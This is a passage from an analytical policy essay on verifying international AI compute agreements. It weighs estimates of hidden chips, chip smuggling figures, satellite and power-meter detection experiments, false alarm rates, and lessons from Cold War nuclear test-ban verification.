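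The estimate is for what China holds when the agreement starts, assuming that the United States carries out the plan's policies competently, that China runs its diversion effort competently, and that the effort begins one year before the agreement. The estimate would presumably be higher if China started earlier or the United States carried out the policies carelessly.

The estimate combines modelling with judgement. In the main discussion of the plan, one author mentions that the AI Futures Project has a "model of black sites" as well as one of AI progress, and adds that it is not obvious how a contest with a covert project would turn out. The follow-up post calls the covert-project analysis the team's "current best guess" and says that many members had different intuitions about the subject while writing, and that they remain substantially uncertain. The width of the interval, whose upper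 end is 14 times its lower end, reflects some of this doubt. A reader cannot tell from the interval alone how much of the spread comes from disagreement within the team and how much from doubts that all its members share.

A detection probability is the chance of catching a violation of a given size. The AI Futures Project instead asks how large a violation could be without leaving clear proof. A competent cheater that knows this limit will stop just below it, so the United States will by definition have no unambiguous evidence.

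The interval implies some rough detection probabilities, with a few more assumptions. Suppose that 10% of the authors' probability lies below 0.1% and 10% above 1.4%, and that any diversion beyond China's limit would produce unambiguous evidence. Then a diversion of just over 1.4% of the world's compute has a 90% chance of producing such evidence, one of about 0.75% (the median) has a 50% chance, and one of 0.1% has only a 10% chance. The other proposals lack a curve like this. But these percentages express how unsure the authors are about China's abilities, and nobody has observed how often such diversions are detected.

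These estimates also cover only the period up to the start of the agreement. In the same discussion, someone who appears to be one of the plan's authors points out that the median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is "before accounting for detection". A secret project would have to operate for years afterwards while the other side kept looking for it.

The estimate also counts a diversion as detected only if the evidence is unambiguous. China might divert 1% of the world's compute and leave many suspicious signs, each with a possible innocent explanation. Requiring unambiguous evidence avoids most false alarms, but it also counts as undetected some diversions that a less demanding government would act on. In a related objection, Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan aims for an agreement that works without trust, but the parties would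 still have to trust each other's initial declarations of compute and the rules about what counts as evidence.

### How the estimate supports the plan

The plan can tolerate some hidden compute because a secret project with few chips would make slow progress. The AI Futures Project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would be six times slower with a tenth of the research compute, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. If a second tenfold cut had the same effect, a project with a hundredth of the compute would be 36 times slower, or between 12 and 64 times slower using the ends of the interval. The argument depends on a reasonably good limit on how much compute China can hide, but not directly on the chance of catching China.

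Retellings of the estimate leave out some of its conditions. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the plan, reports that the plan's authors expect to locate 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% is just above the top of the quoted interval, so it is a cautious single figure. The post concludes that the United States can be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are in monitored data centres. This does not follow, because the quoted interval is a share of the world's compute. If China held 10% of the world's compute, hiding 1.4% of the world's total would mean hiding 14% of its own.

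Rodriguez and Cox write in their summary of the plan that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that parties could declare. That figure describes where the chips are before anyone tries to move them. It is of little use for predicting how many would stay there once a government had a reason to hide some, which is the question the supplement addresses.

Friedman also doubts that the United States could carry out the policies the estimate depends on. According to Friedman, the project concedes in its own assessment that many essential verification systems do not exist yet and that core work on several of them has not started or is behind schedule, while its scenario goes from prototypes to near-complete accounting of the world's compute in about three years. If that schedule slipped, the interval of 0.1% to 1.4% would no longer apply, and the quoted estimate includes no alternative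 for a less successful effort.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* raises more concern about declared compute. The "dry tinder" is the large stock of chips that the plan allows countries to build up but forbids them to use for certain research. A country that broke the agreement could redirect these chips quickly, and detection that took several days might come too late. The author, who disclaims expertise in verification, thinks high reliability would be very hard to achieve against an adversary, especially one with millions of capable AI systems searching for weaknesses. The estimate for covert projects does not cover this danger, because these chips would be in known buildings.

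Other participants think the danger from covert projects is smaller. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement put the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project above 70%. This is a detection probability, but it is informal and has no time limit. It also assumes a different agreement, under which the powers have dismantled the advanced chip industry and a cheater has perhaps 100,000 chips left. Separately from detection, the commenter added that governments afraid enough of AI to sign such an agreement might not try to cheat at all.

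### A comparison with actual smuggling

Some evidence about real diversion comes from American export controls, which are not an agreement of this kind. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90% confidence, that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's total compute.

The plan's median of 1.5 million is more than twice the smugglers' 660,000 H100-equivalents, so the plan does not assume that a state effort would achieve less than smugglers already have. The comparison is less reassuring as a share of the world's compute. The smugglers' total is around 3% of a world stock of about 20 million chips, which is more than twice the upper end of the plan's interval. This comparison is loose because chips differ in speed and the plan assumes much stricter controls than the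 smugglers faced, but it shows how much the estimate relies on those controls working.

Epoch AI also reports that evidence from indictments and investigative journalism points to nearly 300,000 diverted or missing H100-equivalents. That is a little under half of the smuggled compute if the median estimate is right, and less than a fifth if the true total is 1.6 million. These fractions are estimates based on violations that took place, but they aren't detection probabilities for a future agreement, because the evidence emerged over several years and often after the chips had arrived.

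### Calculated and judged figures

| Analysis | Figure | Compute it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | 232,000 inspections a year for 90% detection of a run above 10²⁵ FLOP | 10 million chips, all known to inspectors | Sampling formula; 90% chosen in advance |
| Baker | 58,000 to 580,000 inspections a year for 90% detection | 2.5 billion chips, all open to sampling | Sampling formula; 90% chosen in advance |
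| AI Futures Project | 0.1% to 1.4% of world compute diverted without unambiguous evidence | Hidden compute at the start of an agreement | Model and expert judgement |
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025 | Chips taken to China despite export controls | Estimate from evidence of past smuggling |

Anyone who disagrees with an assumption in the sampling calculations can change it and recalculate. Two rival governments doing this separately would get the same result from the same inputs. The estimate of hidden compute is harder to check because it depends partly on intuitions, which differed even within the team. Further research could narrow the estimate, as the AI Futures Project expects, but a government's ability to keep secrets can't be calculated with a formula.

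The judged figure can make the calculated ones irrelevant. Suppose a country has hidden between 0.1% and 1.4% of a world stock of 20 million chips as fast as H100s, which is 20,000 to 280,000 chips. At half their theoretical speed, 20,000 chips could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 12 days, and inspections of registered chips would have no chance of finding it. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take the same 20,000 chips more than three years, but 280,000 could finish it in 12 weeks. An agreement with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is therefore vulnerable even at the bottom of the interval, while the risk to one with a threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP depends heavily on how many chips are hidden.

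## First explanation: detection has not been measured

The simplest explanation for the missing figures is that nobody has measured them. Shavit and Baker could calculate the chance of drawing a violating chip from a register without running experiments, but most other methods have no such formula. How often an analyst recognises a data centre from above, or a power meter reveals a secret training run, depends on real buildings, machines and people, so any figure not based on tests would be a guess.

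The dates support this explanation. The eight proposals appeared in 2024 and 2025. As late as April 2026, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no published study had quantified how often power measurements would wrongly indicate AI training. Experiments followed that autumn. Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp, who had both co-written the 2025 survey by Baker and colleagues, each co-wrote a paper on one of these experiments. Both papers report detection rates, whereas the survey gave no detection probabilities, which suggests that the two lacked evidence in 2025 and had no objection to numbers as such.

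### What a perfect score is worth

There is little evidence on how reliably hidden compute can be detected. Koopmanschap and Barten rely on a single analysis, Joshua Clymer's 2025 test of his satellite-image classifier. The classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample but none of the four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 megawatts). Koopmanschap and Barten do not report how many large sites the sample contained, or how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres.

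The number of sites matters because a mediocre method can get a perfect score on a short test. If a method misses a share m of all sites, it will find all n sites in a test with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians treat a miss rate as ruled out when this probability falls below 5%. Solving (1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

highest miss rate not ruled out = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Sites in the test, all found | Highest miss rate not ruled out | Lowest detection probability not ruled out |
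|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 74% |
| 30 | 10% | 90% |
| 100 | 3% | 97% |
| 300 | 1% | 99% |

If Clymer's sample had 30 large sites, the classifier might still miss one in ten. The four misses are also weak evidence, because a method that detects half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6% of the time.

The same rule applies to false alarms, with innocent buildings as the test cases. In the earlier illustration with 30,000 candidate sites, true alarms equalled false ones only when the false alarm rate fell to about 0.009%. To show that a classifier is that good, testers would need to run it on about 33,000 innocent buildings without a single false alarm. A test of that size is feasible, since pictures of ordinary buildings are plentiful and a computer can check them.

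Large data centres are scarcer, and Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 above 10 megawatts worldwide. If a classifier found all of them, we could infer that its miss rate was at most 0.2% to 0.9%, depending on the true number of data centres. That would be an excellent result, but it would apply only to data centres that nobody was hiding.

### Detectability by size

Koopmanschap and Barten use data on cooling equipment to extend the analysis to facilities of other sizes. A facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. Towers stand out on a building that size because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43% of larger buildings.

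| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | US commercial buildings with this kind of cooling | Detectable if nobody hides it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² | Mostly |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² | Mostly |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% of all buildings, with 19% of floor space | Much harder |
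| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air conditioning | 43% of all buildings, with 58% of floor space | Not from outside |

These percentages roughly indicate the false alarm rate. An analyst who flagged every smaller building with a cooling tower would flag 3% of smaller buildings. Checking the size and position of the towers would rule out many of these, because a data centre's towers stand on the ground in tall arrays, while many other buildings have small units on the roof. Flagging every smaller building with packaged air conditioning would flag 43%, and examining the equipment more closely would not help much.

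Electricity records have a similar weakness. A steady load of 10 megawatts is easy to see in a utility's accounts, but it could also come from a smelter, a paper mill, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. If the data centre draws only 0.1 megawatts, it is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

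Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that little evidence supports the boundary at 10,000 H100-equivalents. They argue that one study is enough to show that detection is possible at that size, but not to establish the smallest size anyone could detect. With more effort, analysts might find smaller facilities, and intelligence agencies may have abilities that published research does not reflect.

They also call active concealment "under-investigated", though they think a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues expected in 2025 that it would be hard to use satellite images and public information to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise hidden and well guarded. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) noted that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centres would be, and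 set out to assess whether heat, sound and visual surveillance could detect them.

Test results on undisguised sites don't reliably predict how well a classifier will detect disguised ones, because the owner can choose which clues to remove. Cooling towers reveal 10,000 H100-equivalents only when the building is small. If the owner puts the same chips in a large factory, the site will resemble the 43% of large buildings where a cooling tower is normal. The classifier's score above 10 megawatts might then fall substantially, and we can't estimate the drop from the existing test.

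### An uncertain count of chips

Inspectors could avoid some of this searching if they knew exactly how many chips existed and who had them, since a hidden data centre could not hold more chips than were missing. Epoch AI has not traced about 4.5 million chips to an owning company. It attributes 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small known companies and some unknown.

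Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres accounts for only 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, although the catalogue never aimed to cover smaller sites. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of compute. Clymer's classifier did well at 10 megawatts, so recognising a data centre in an image is evidently easier than knowing which images to check.

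Smuggling makes the count even less certain. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China. The difference between those figures would fill about 130 data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents each.

Much of this uncertainty comes from a detection rate that nobody has measured. To estimate a total from known cases, Epoch AI has to assume what share of the diverted chips was detected. Its 90% interval for that share is 10% to 80%, with a median of 25% (a note to the same report puts the upper end at 60%). Lacking better evidence, it draws partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments.

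Even a good record of past cases might not be enough to estimate the probability of detection, because when a few large cases make up most of the total, the share detected depends heavily on luck. Two alleged schemes account for about 250,000 of the roughly 280,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's list of diversions. If investigators and journalists had missed both, the list would total about 30,000.

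### Tests on declared workloads

Research on declared compute, where inspectors know where the chips are, has got further. Inspectors want to check, for example, that a data centre whose owner declared it was only doing inference (running finished AI models for users) isn't training a new model.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, the successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of training and inference with 17 AI models and of 25 other kinds of activity. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models it was not trained on.

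Accuracy combines missed violations and false alarms in one figure and depends on the mix of cases in the test, so it is not a detection probability. More than half of these recordings were of training, whereas a data centre that had honestly declared only inference would have no training to record.

Gargiulo and Kulp then tried to fool their own classifier with four ways of disguising training as inference. They tested it on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but 48% to 88% for the fourth, which trains only a small set of added weights and scatters the updates among long stretches of inference. Adding a rule based on the brief dip in power when the weights change raised detection to at least 98%. The disguises also made training 28% to 69% slower.

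That is a strong result against the disguises they tried. However, they designed the extra rule after seeing the fourth disguise succeed, and a real cheater could respond to it. They also report an experiment by Rahman and Tajdari that used readings from the chip's own sensors. It averaged 98% across twenty disguises but reached only 43% on the hardest. An operator who controls the chip could also falsify such readings.

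Inspectors may not be able to put a probe on every chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask what inspectors could learn from one meter on the power supply to a whole data centre. When many chips train a model together, they alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in a rhythm. The paper's method tracks this rhythm even when its speed drifts. On simulated five-minute recordings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training at a false alarm rate of 1%.

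A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute recording would produce about three false alarms a day, so for longer periods Kimpson and colleagues accumulate evidence across recordings before raising an alarm. They tested this method against the best of eight disguises, which varies the amount of computing in each cycle so much that it hides training in 73% of recordings. Over a full day, the method still caught 87% of 200 simulated runs. It raised 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of innocent work. In a small-scale test, the disguise also nearly doubled the computation needed to train a model to the same standard.

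These results specify a violation, a time limit, a detection probability and a false alarm rate, which is almost everything that the proposals leave out. But they come from a simulation, and Kimpson and colleagues had to devise the inference part without checking it against real recordings. The actual false alarm rate could be higher, because large batches of inference can have a regular rhythm too. A cheater could also put batteries between the meter and the chips to smooth out the rhythm. Operators may install such equipment for innocent reasons, since the swings in power cause problems for the grid.

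The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) records what the declared work looks like and flags anything that differs from it, whereas the previous two methods look for signs of training. Inspectors therefore need no examples of cheating to set it up. The test again used a single H200, this time with one small model. The declared work consisted of reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson hid 188 bursts of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes, among ordinary inference. The monitor caught all 188, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

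By the 3/n rule, the miss rate is at most about 1.6% if the bursts are independent trials. They probably aren't fully independent, since they all came from the same chip on the same day and used the same disguise.

The false alarm rate is much less certain. The chip was idle for nearly all of the 8.8 hours and generated text for only 0.475 hours. The monitor raised no alarm in that time, but the true rate could still be as high as 3/0.475, or 6.3 an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would be unworkable for a large data centre, because 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 a day.

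Better figures would not be hard to get. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor raises less than one false alarm per chip per year, a laboratory needs three chip-years of operation without a false alarm. It could collect that much data in 26 hours by running known work on 1,000 chips, assuming false alarms on different chips are independent.

An operator could also lower the detection rate by cheating while inspectors record the declared work, which they have to do on the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training (90 seconds in total) to the 340 samples that set the alarm threshold, and detection of the hardest disguise fell from 100% to zero. The monitor raised no extra alarms on declared work, so the inspectors would have had no warning. Kimpson recommends supervising the recording and later testing the monitor with known training that closely resembles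 the declared work.

### Faults and violations

A detector may correctly raise an alarm when no violation has occurred. Kimpson's monitor flags any undeclared work, and an operator might have departed from the declaration by accident or for a good reason. Kimpson therefore compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which inspectors must investigate but which does not establish a breach.

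Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a system in which devices store digital fingerprints of the data going in and out of AI servers. Inspectors later pick random samples and have the computation repeated to see whether the results match. A mismatch could mean that the operator lied about the work, but it could also come from a cosmic ray that flipped a bit or from checking software that misjudged an unusual case. Cankaya calls the difficulty of telling these cases apart the attribution problem.

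If operators can dismiss every mismatch as a malfunction, cheating carries little risk. But if inspectors treat every malfunction as a deliberate breach, Cankaya writes, the agreement "will quickly collapse under false positives". Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day, so even one fault per million workloads would produce several mismatches daily.

Testing could help by establishing how many faults are normal. If an honest data centre averages ten unexplained mismatches a month, and they occur independently, it would have 20 or more in a month about once in 24 years, so inspectors who saw 20 could reasonably demand an explanation. But it would have 13 or more about one month in five, so a cheater who caused three extra mismatches a month would probably go unnoticed. A cheater might prefer unreliable equipment during the tests, because a higher normal rate would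 make extra mismatches harder to detect later.

Cankaya calls for tests to identify the typical false positives and their causes. The parties would also need to agree on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations that ends with a finding of either error or malice. Cankaya doesn't specify what those investigations would involve, partly because that is a political question, but their content affects the detection probability. If monitoring detects 90% of violations but investigators can prove only a third of those, a cheater runs a 30% risk of exposure. The laboratory experiments measure only how often monitoring detects a violation, not how often investigators can prove it.

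### Where the explanation falls short

The lack of tests is a good reason for the missing figures on power monitoring, at least until the autumn of 2026, but a weaker one for the missing false alarm rates. Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each needed one chip and one current probe, which somebody could have arranged earlier. Running a satellite classifier over pictures of ordinary buildings would take little effort, yet in July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten cited a detection rate for large data centres without a false alarm rate. Authors who considered these numbers essential would probably have asked for them sooner.

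The chance of finding hidden compute, by contrast, really is difficult to measure. Researchers can't assemble a sample of successfully hidden data centres, so they would have to stage some, and a small trial would prove little. If inspectors found nine out of ten disguised sites, their true detection probability could still be as low as 61%. To show that it is at least 90%, they would have to find 29 out of 29. At about $30,000 per H100, the price implied by an estimate in the survey by Baker and colleagues, the chips for 29 sites of 10,000 would cost $8.7 billion. A test of satellites could use heaters and real cooling plants instead of chips. That would not work for testing whistleblower programmes, because the staff of a mock data centre would have no crime to report and no reason to fear punishment.

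The absence of tests also can't explain why proposals lack detection goals. Nuclear inspectors had such goals before they knew whether they could meet them. Even without tests, a proposal could give an openly uncertain estimate, like the AI Futures Project's range for hidden compute.

Setting a goal would help experimenters decide how much testing is enough. If the parties could tolerate one false alarm per chip per day, three chip-days without an alarm would be enough evidence. If they could tolerate only one per chip per year, Kimpson's 8.8 hours of declared work would be about 3,000 times too short.

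## Second explanation: the acceptable level of doubt is left to negotiators

Experiments can measure how often a monitor raises false alarms, but how many false alarms two rival governments should accept is a political choice. Researchers may have left detection probabilities out of their proposals because they think governments should make that choice.

This deference is easy to confuse with deliberate vagueness. Authors or governments might avoid a figure because rivals can agree on words more easily than on numbers. The two motives should lead to different proposals, because an author who defers to governments can still tell them what each level of assurance would require, while one who wants to protect a negotiation would rather publish no figures.

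### Three inspections or seven

Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that governments, not engineers, decide how much doubt is acceptable, and gives the example of the 1963 talks between the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union on banning all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. Daley writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

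The American records support this. According to the US State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, President Kennedy's administration disagreed internally about how many inspections it needed. The chief US negotiator, Arthur Dean, had discussed the number informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. Afterwards the Soviets believed that Washington would accept two to four inspections a year, while Dean insisted that he had mentioned eight to ten. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept the lower number, but Kennedy said nobody had offered it.

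Washington's figure kept falling. It was seven inspections a year by early 1963, and *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, a newspaper report from April, put the latest Western offer at apparently 30 inspections over seven years, or a little over four a year. Seismology was probably not improving fast enough to halve the need for inspections in a few months.

In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner suggested to Kennedy that the United States could accept three inspections a year for the whole Soviet Union and ask for another two that inspectors could use only in the Kurile Islands. About 38% of Soviet earthquakes occurred in the Kuriles, which had no important military installations. Wiesner thought this arrangement would deter secret tests about as well as five inspections anywhere. The arithmetic supports his view, because if inspectors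 spread five visits in proportion to earthquakes, 1.9 of them would go to the Kuriles anyway.

He recommended a five-year quota of 15 visits for the whole country, with no more than four in any one year, and 10 for the Kuriles, with no more than three a year. Khrushchev could then say he had conceded only three visits a year for the whole country, and Kennedy could say inspectors might make seven in a single year.

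Wiesner used earthquake statistics to design a compromise, but he did not derive the number of inspections from a detection probability. Doing so would have required a figure for how many tremors remained unexplained and how many secret tests mattered. Suppose, for illustration, that seismographs left 70 unexplained tremors a year and that inspectors visited a random selection of them:

| Secret tests among the 70 tremors | Chance that 3 inspections find at least one | Chance that 7 inspections find at least one |
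|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 10% |
| 10 | 37% | 68% |

Inspectors would do better than this by investigating the most suspicious tremors. Even so, a government that feared a single test would find both quotas inadequate, while one that feared only a long series might accept either.

The dispute over numbers may not have decided the outcome. Wiesner suspected that Khrushchev might not want a ban at all, or that internal politics might prevent him from accepting more than three inspections. On 15 July 1963, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer and refused all inspections. The three governments then banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground.

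### What the acceptable doubt depends on

Allan Krass discusses this choice in *The politics of verification*, a chapter of a 1985 book for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Seismologists can calculate the probability that a network of instruments detects an explosion of a given strength, but better seismology would not have settled how high that probability should be. A government might demand 90% if it wants to be sure of catching a cheat, or settle for 30% if it thinks that risk is enough to deter cheating. Krass writes that there is "no objective answer", because the choice depends on how hostile the parties are and on what each stands to gain or lose from a violation.

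Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, express the same dependence in a formal model. One state promises not to arm, and another monitors it and rewards it for complying. Leaving out the model's discount for future benefits, the promise holds if

(s + d × (1 − s)) × R ≥ s × G − c

Here s is the chance that, in a given period, a secret arms programme succeeds, and d is the chance that monitoring detects it. R is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer, G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than if caught and punished, and c is the cost of the programme. The left side is the cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. The cheat loses the reward if inspectors catch it, and also if the programme succeeds, because the new weapons then become known.

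With a reward of 1, a cost of 0.1 and a 10% chance of success, the detection probability has to be at least 33% if the weapons are worth 5, and at least 89% if they are worth 10. Doubling the value of the weapons raises the required probability from roughly Krass's lower figure to his higher one, with no change in the monitoring equipment.

For an AI agreement, the prize is whatever a government thinks it could gain from a secret lead in AI. A government that expects a permanent advantage will be much more tempted to cheat than one that expects rivals to catch up within months. Researchers can't settle which expectation is right by testing power meters. The model also doesn't cover false alarms, since Coe and Vaynman assume that there are none.

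Governments can also accept only so much monitoring, because inspectors learn more than whether a party is complying. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. They argue that Iraq obstructed inspections in the 1990s because it expected the United States to use the information to overthrow Saddam Hussein. By contrast, the great powers were able to limit large warships between the world wars because they could count the ships through espionage, without inspectors. No agreement is possible if deterring cheating requires more monitoring than the inspected state can safely allow.

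Daley applies this to data centres. An inspector checking for a forbidden training run might also learn how quickly a state can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. If a state fears this, it will restrict access, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying.

Daley also draws on Gallagher's *The Politics of Verification*, a study of US test ban policy from Eisenhower to Clinton. Gallagher finds that the assumptions behind American policy shaped domestic debates in ways that made stable agreements harder to reach. Coe and Vaynman doubt that domestic politics is the main obstacle. They think hawks are hard to satisfy only because each side refuses the intrusive monitoring that would reassure the other side's hawks.

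Daley combines the two accounts into a loop. Fear of spying limits access, and domestic opponents use the remaining doubt to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better technology doesn't necessarily help, because an instrument that detects more violations may also reveal more secrets.

This is a good reason for researchers not to say that a 90% chance of detection is enough, but a weaker reason not to estimate what a method can achieve. Daley himself says that instruments have detection limits, that false alarm rates can be measured, and that both narrow the range within which politicians choose.

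### "Adequate" and "effective" verification

American governments have had to state their standard for verification when asking the Senate to approve a treaty. In the 1970s the standard was "adequate" verification. President Reagan's administration replaced this with "effective" verification, which it presented as stricter.

Krass quotes two principles from Eugene Rostow, Reagan's first arms control director. The administration would first decide which limits were strategically important and then work out how to verify them, instead of restricting itself to what satellites could already detect. It would also seek provisions that revealed real threats in good time and made ambiguous situations less likely. Krass was unimpressed by the change of word, since some ambiguity is unavoidable and the administration still had to decide how much it could tolerate.

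The debate over the 1987 INF Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, produced a clearer definition. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* reports that Paul Nitze, a senior US arms control adviser, told senators that no system could guarantee that the Soviets had not hidden some missiles. But a secret force large enough to matter would be costly and risky to keep, and it would become less reliable over time because the Soviets could not test-fly the missiles.

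Under the test now associated with Nitze, verification is effective if the United States can detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond as necessary". The test appears in a statement from the same debate, kept with the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*.

This definition covers two of the four parts of a detection goal, the size of the violation and the time allowed, but gives no numbers for either. Rostow's concern about ambiguity roughly corresponds to the false alarm rate. Neither man gave a detection probability. The Senate still approved the INF Treaty in 1988, so governments can evidently join an agreement without a published detection probability.

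An AI agreement could adopt the same wording. The significant violation would be a training run or a hidden stock of chips above some size, and the time to respond would be Gan's response window. The parties could then argue about the size and the window without discussing whether the chance of detection was 60% or 95%. Part of the test's appeal is that two governments could interpret it differently and both call the same monitoring effective.

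### The uses of vagueness

Cold War negotiators sometimes left terms undefined on purpose. Several treaties relied on "national technical means" of verification, which included spy satellites. Krass points out in the book's next chapter, SIPRI's *Technology and politics*, that none of these treaties defined the phrase. The same treaties defined much smaller matters in great detail.

The Americans wanted to leave the phrase undefined because they did not want to discuss their more sensitive methods with the Soviets, and because an incomplete list might have left the unlisted methods without the treaty's protection against interference. American negotiators believed that the Soviets did not want to recognise US listening posts in other countries. Leaving the phrase undefined also spared both sides a long argument and let them use new technology later.

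Silence helped in a similar way with satellites. The Soviet Union at first called satellite photography illegal, then quietly dropped its objection in 1963. American officials did not publicly admit to photographing Soviet territory until 1978. Krass thinks their silence probably made it easier for Soviet supporters of satellites to win the argument at home.

The SALT II treaty of 1979 showed how vague rules can lead to disputes. The parties could encrypt the data that their missiles transmitted during tests, unless this impeded verification, but they did not specify how much encryption would impede it. By January 1984, Reagan was accusing the Soviets of breaking the rule.

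These examples concern monitoring methods, which a detection goal need not reveal. A party could aim to find 10,000 hidden chips within three months without saying whether it relied on satellites, informers or intercepted messages. But accepting such a goal would hint at what its intelligence services could do.

Officials have disagreed about how much secrecy is wise. Krass quotes General David Jones, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, who thought public discussion of verification endangered intelligence systems. Paul Warnke, the chief SALT II negotiator, suspected American monitoring was better than the Soviets believed, and that telling them more would make them more afraid to cheat. If Warnke was right, a government with good monitoring might gain by publishing a detection probability, while one with poor monitoring would prefer not to publish one.

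A published figure can also be a political liability. Krass describes a proposal to end the production of nuclear explosives. Its supporters would have called verification adequate if it could detect secret production equal to 10% of the US stockpile over ten years. That is 1% a year, which sounds cautious, but 1% of the stockpile was enough for at least 1,000 weapons. Harold Brown, a former defence secretary, predicted that a president who accepted such a standard would end up on the front page of the New York Times. An AI agreement would have the same problem. The AI Futures Project's upper estimate of what China could hide is 1.4% of the world's compute, which sounds small but amounts to 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

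However, opponents can do as much damage without an official figure. Daley's *The politics of verification* (1993) covers later talks on limiting nuclear tests and describes how opponents of a ban misrepresented the uncertainties in American monitoring, then treated them as a fatal flaw. One example is cavity decoupling, in which a state muffles an explosion by setting it off in a large underground chamber. The technique was real, but opponents could assume the most favourable conditions for the cheat and insist that any remaining possibility ruled out a treaty. When there is no agreed detection goal, opponents can raise any such trick as an objection. An agreed goal would at least let supporters reply that a given trick would hide only violations too small to count.

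### The Paris Call

AI diplomacy already has an example of parties agreeing to vague language. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), a declaration signed in November 2026 by a group of governments and companies, lists verification among the areas where the signatories urgently want results.

The commitment to outside testing is much weaker. In Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as a promise to continue what it already does. Elsewhere the signatories commit to rigorous safety standards with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", without the repeated "appropriate", but they leave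 those standards to national authorities. The declaration sets no numerical limits on risk, computing power or anything else.

The wording may well have helped to bring in companies as different as OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, however, that the United States, China, Google and Meta stayed out, and that CeSIA, a French safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. Stanciuc counts six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government lists nine of each.

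The Paris Call is only indirect evidence about compute agreements. It does not limit anyone's chips, so there is no violation to calculate a detection probability for. The published text also does not explain its wording. The signatories may have chosen the wording to avoid a dispute, or they may not have worked out what they wanted.

### Researchers with no negotiation to protect

Most of the AI proposals come from researchers who don't represent a government. They may still want governments to like their plans, which would give them some motive to hide an unflattering number. But none of the AI authors discussed so far gives negotiating room as a reason for leaving a figure out.

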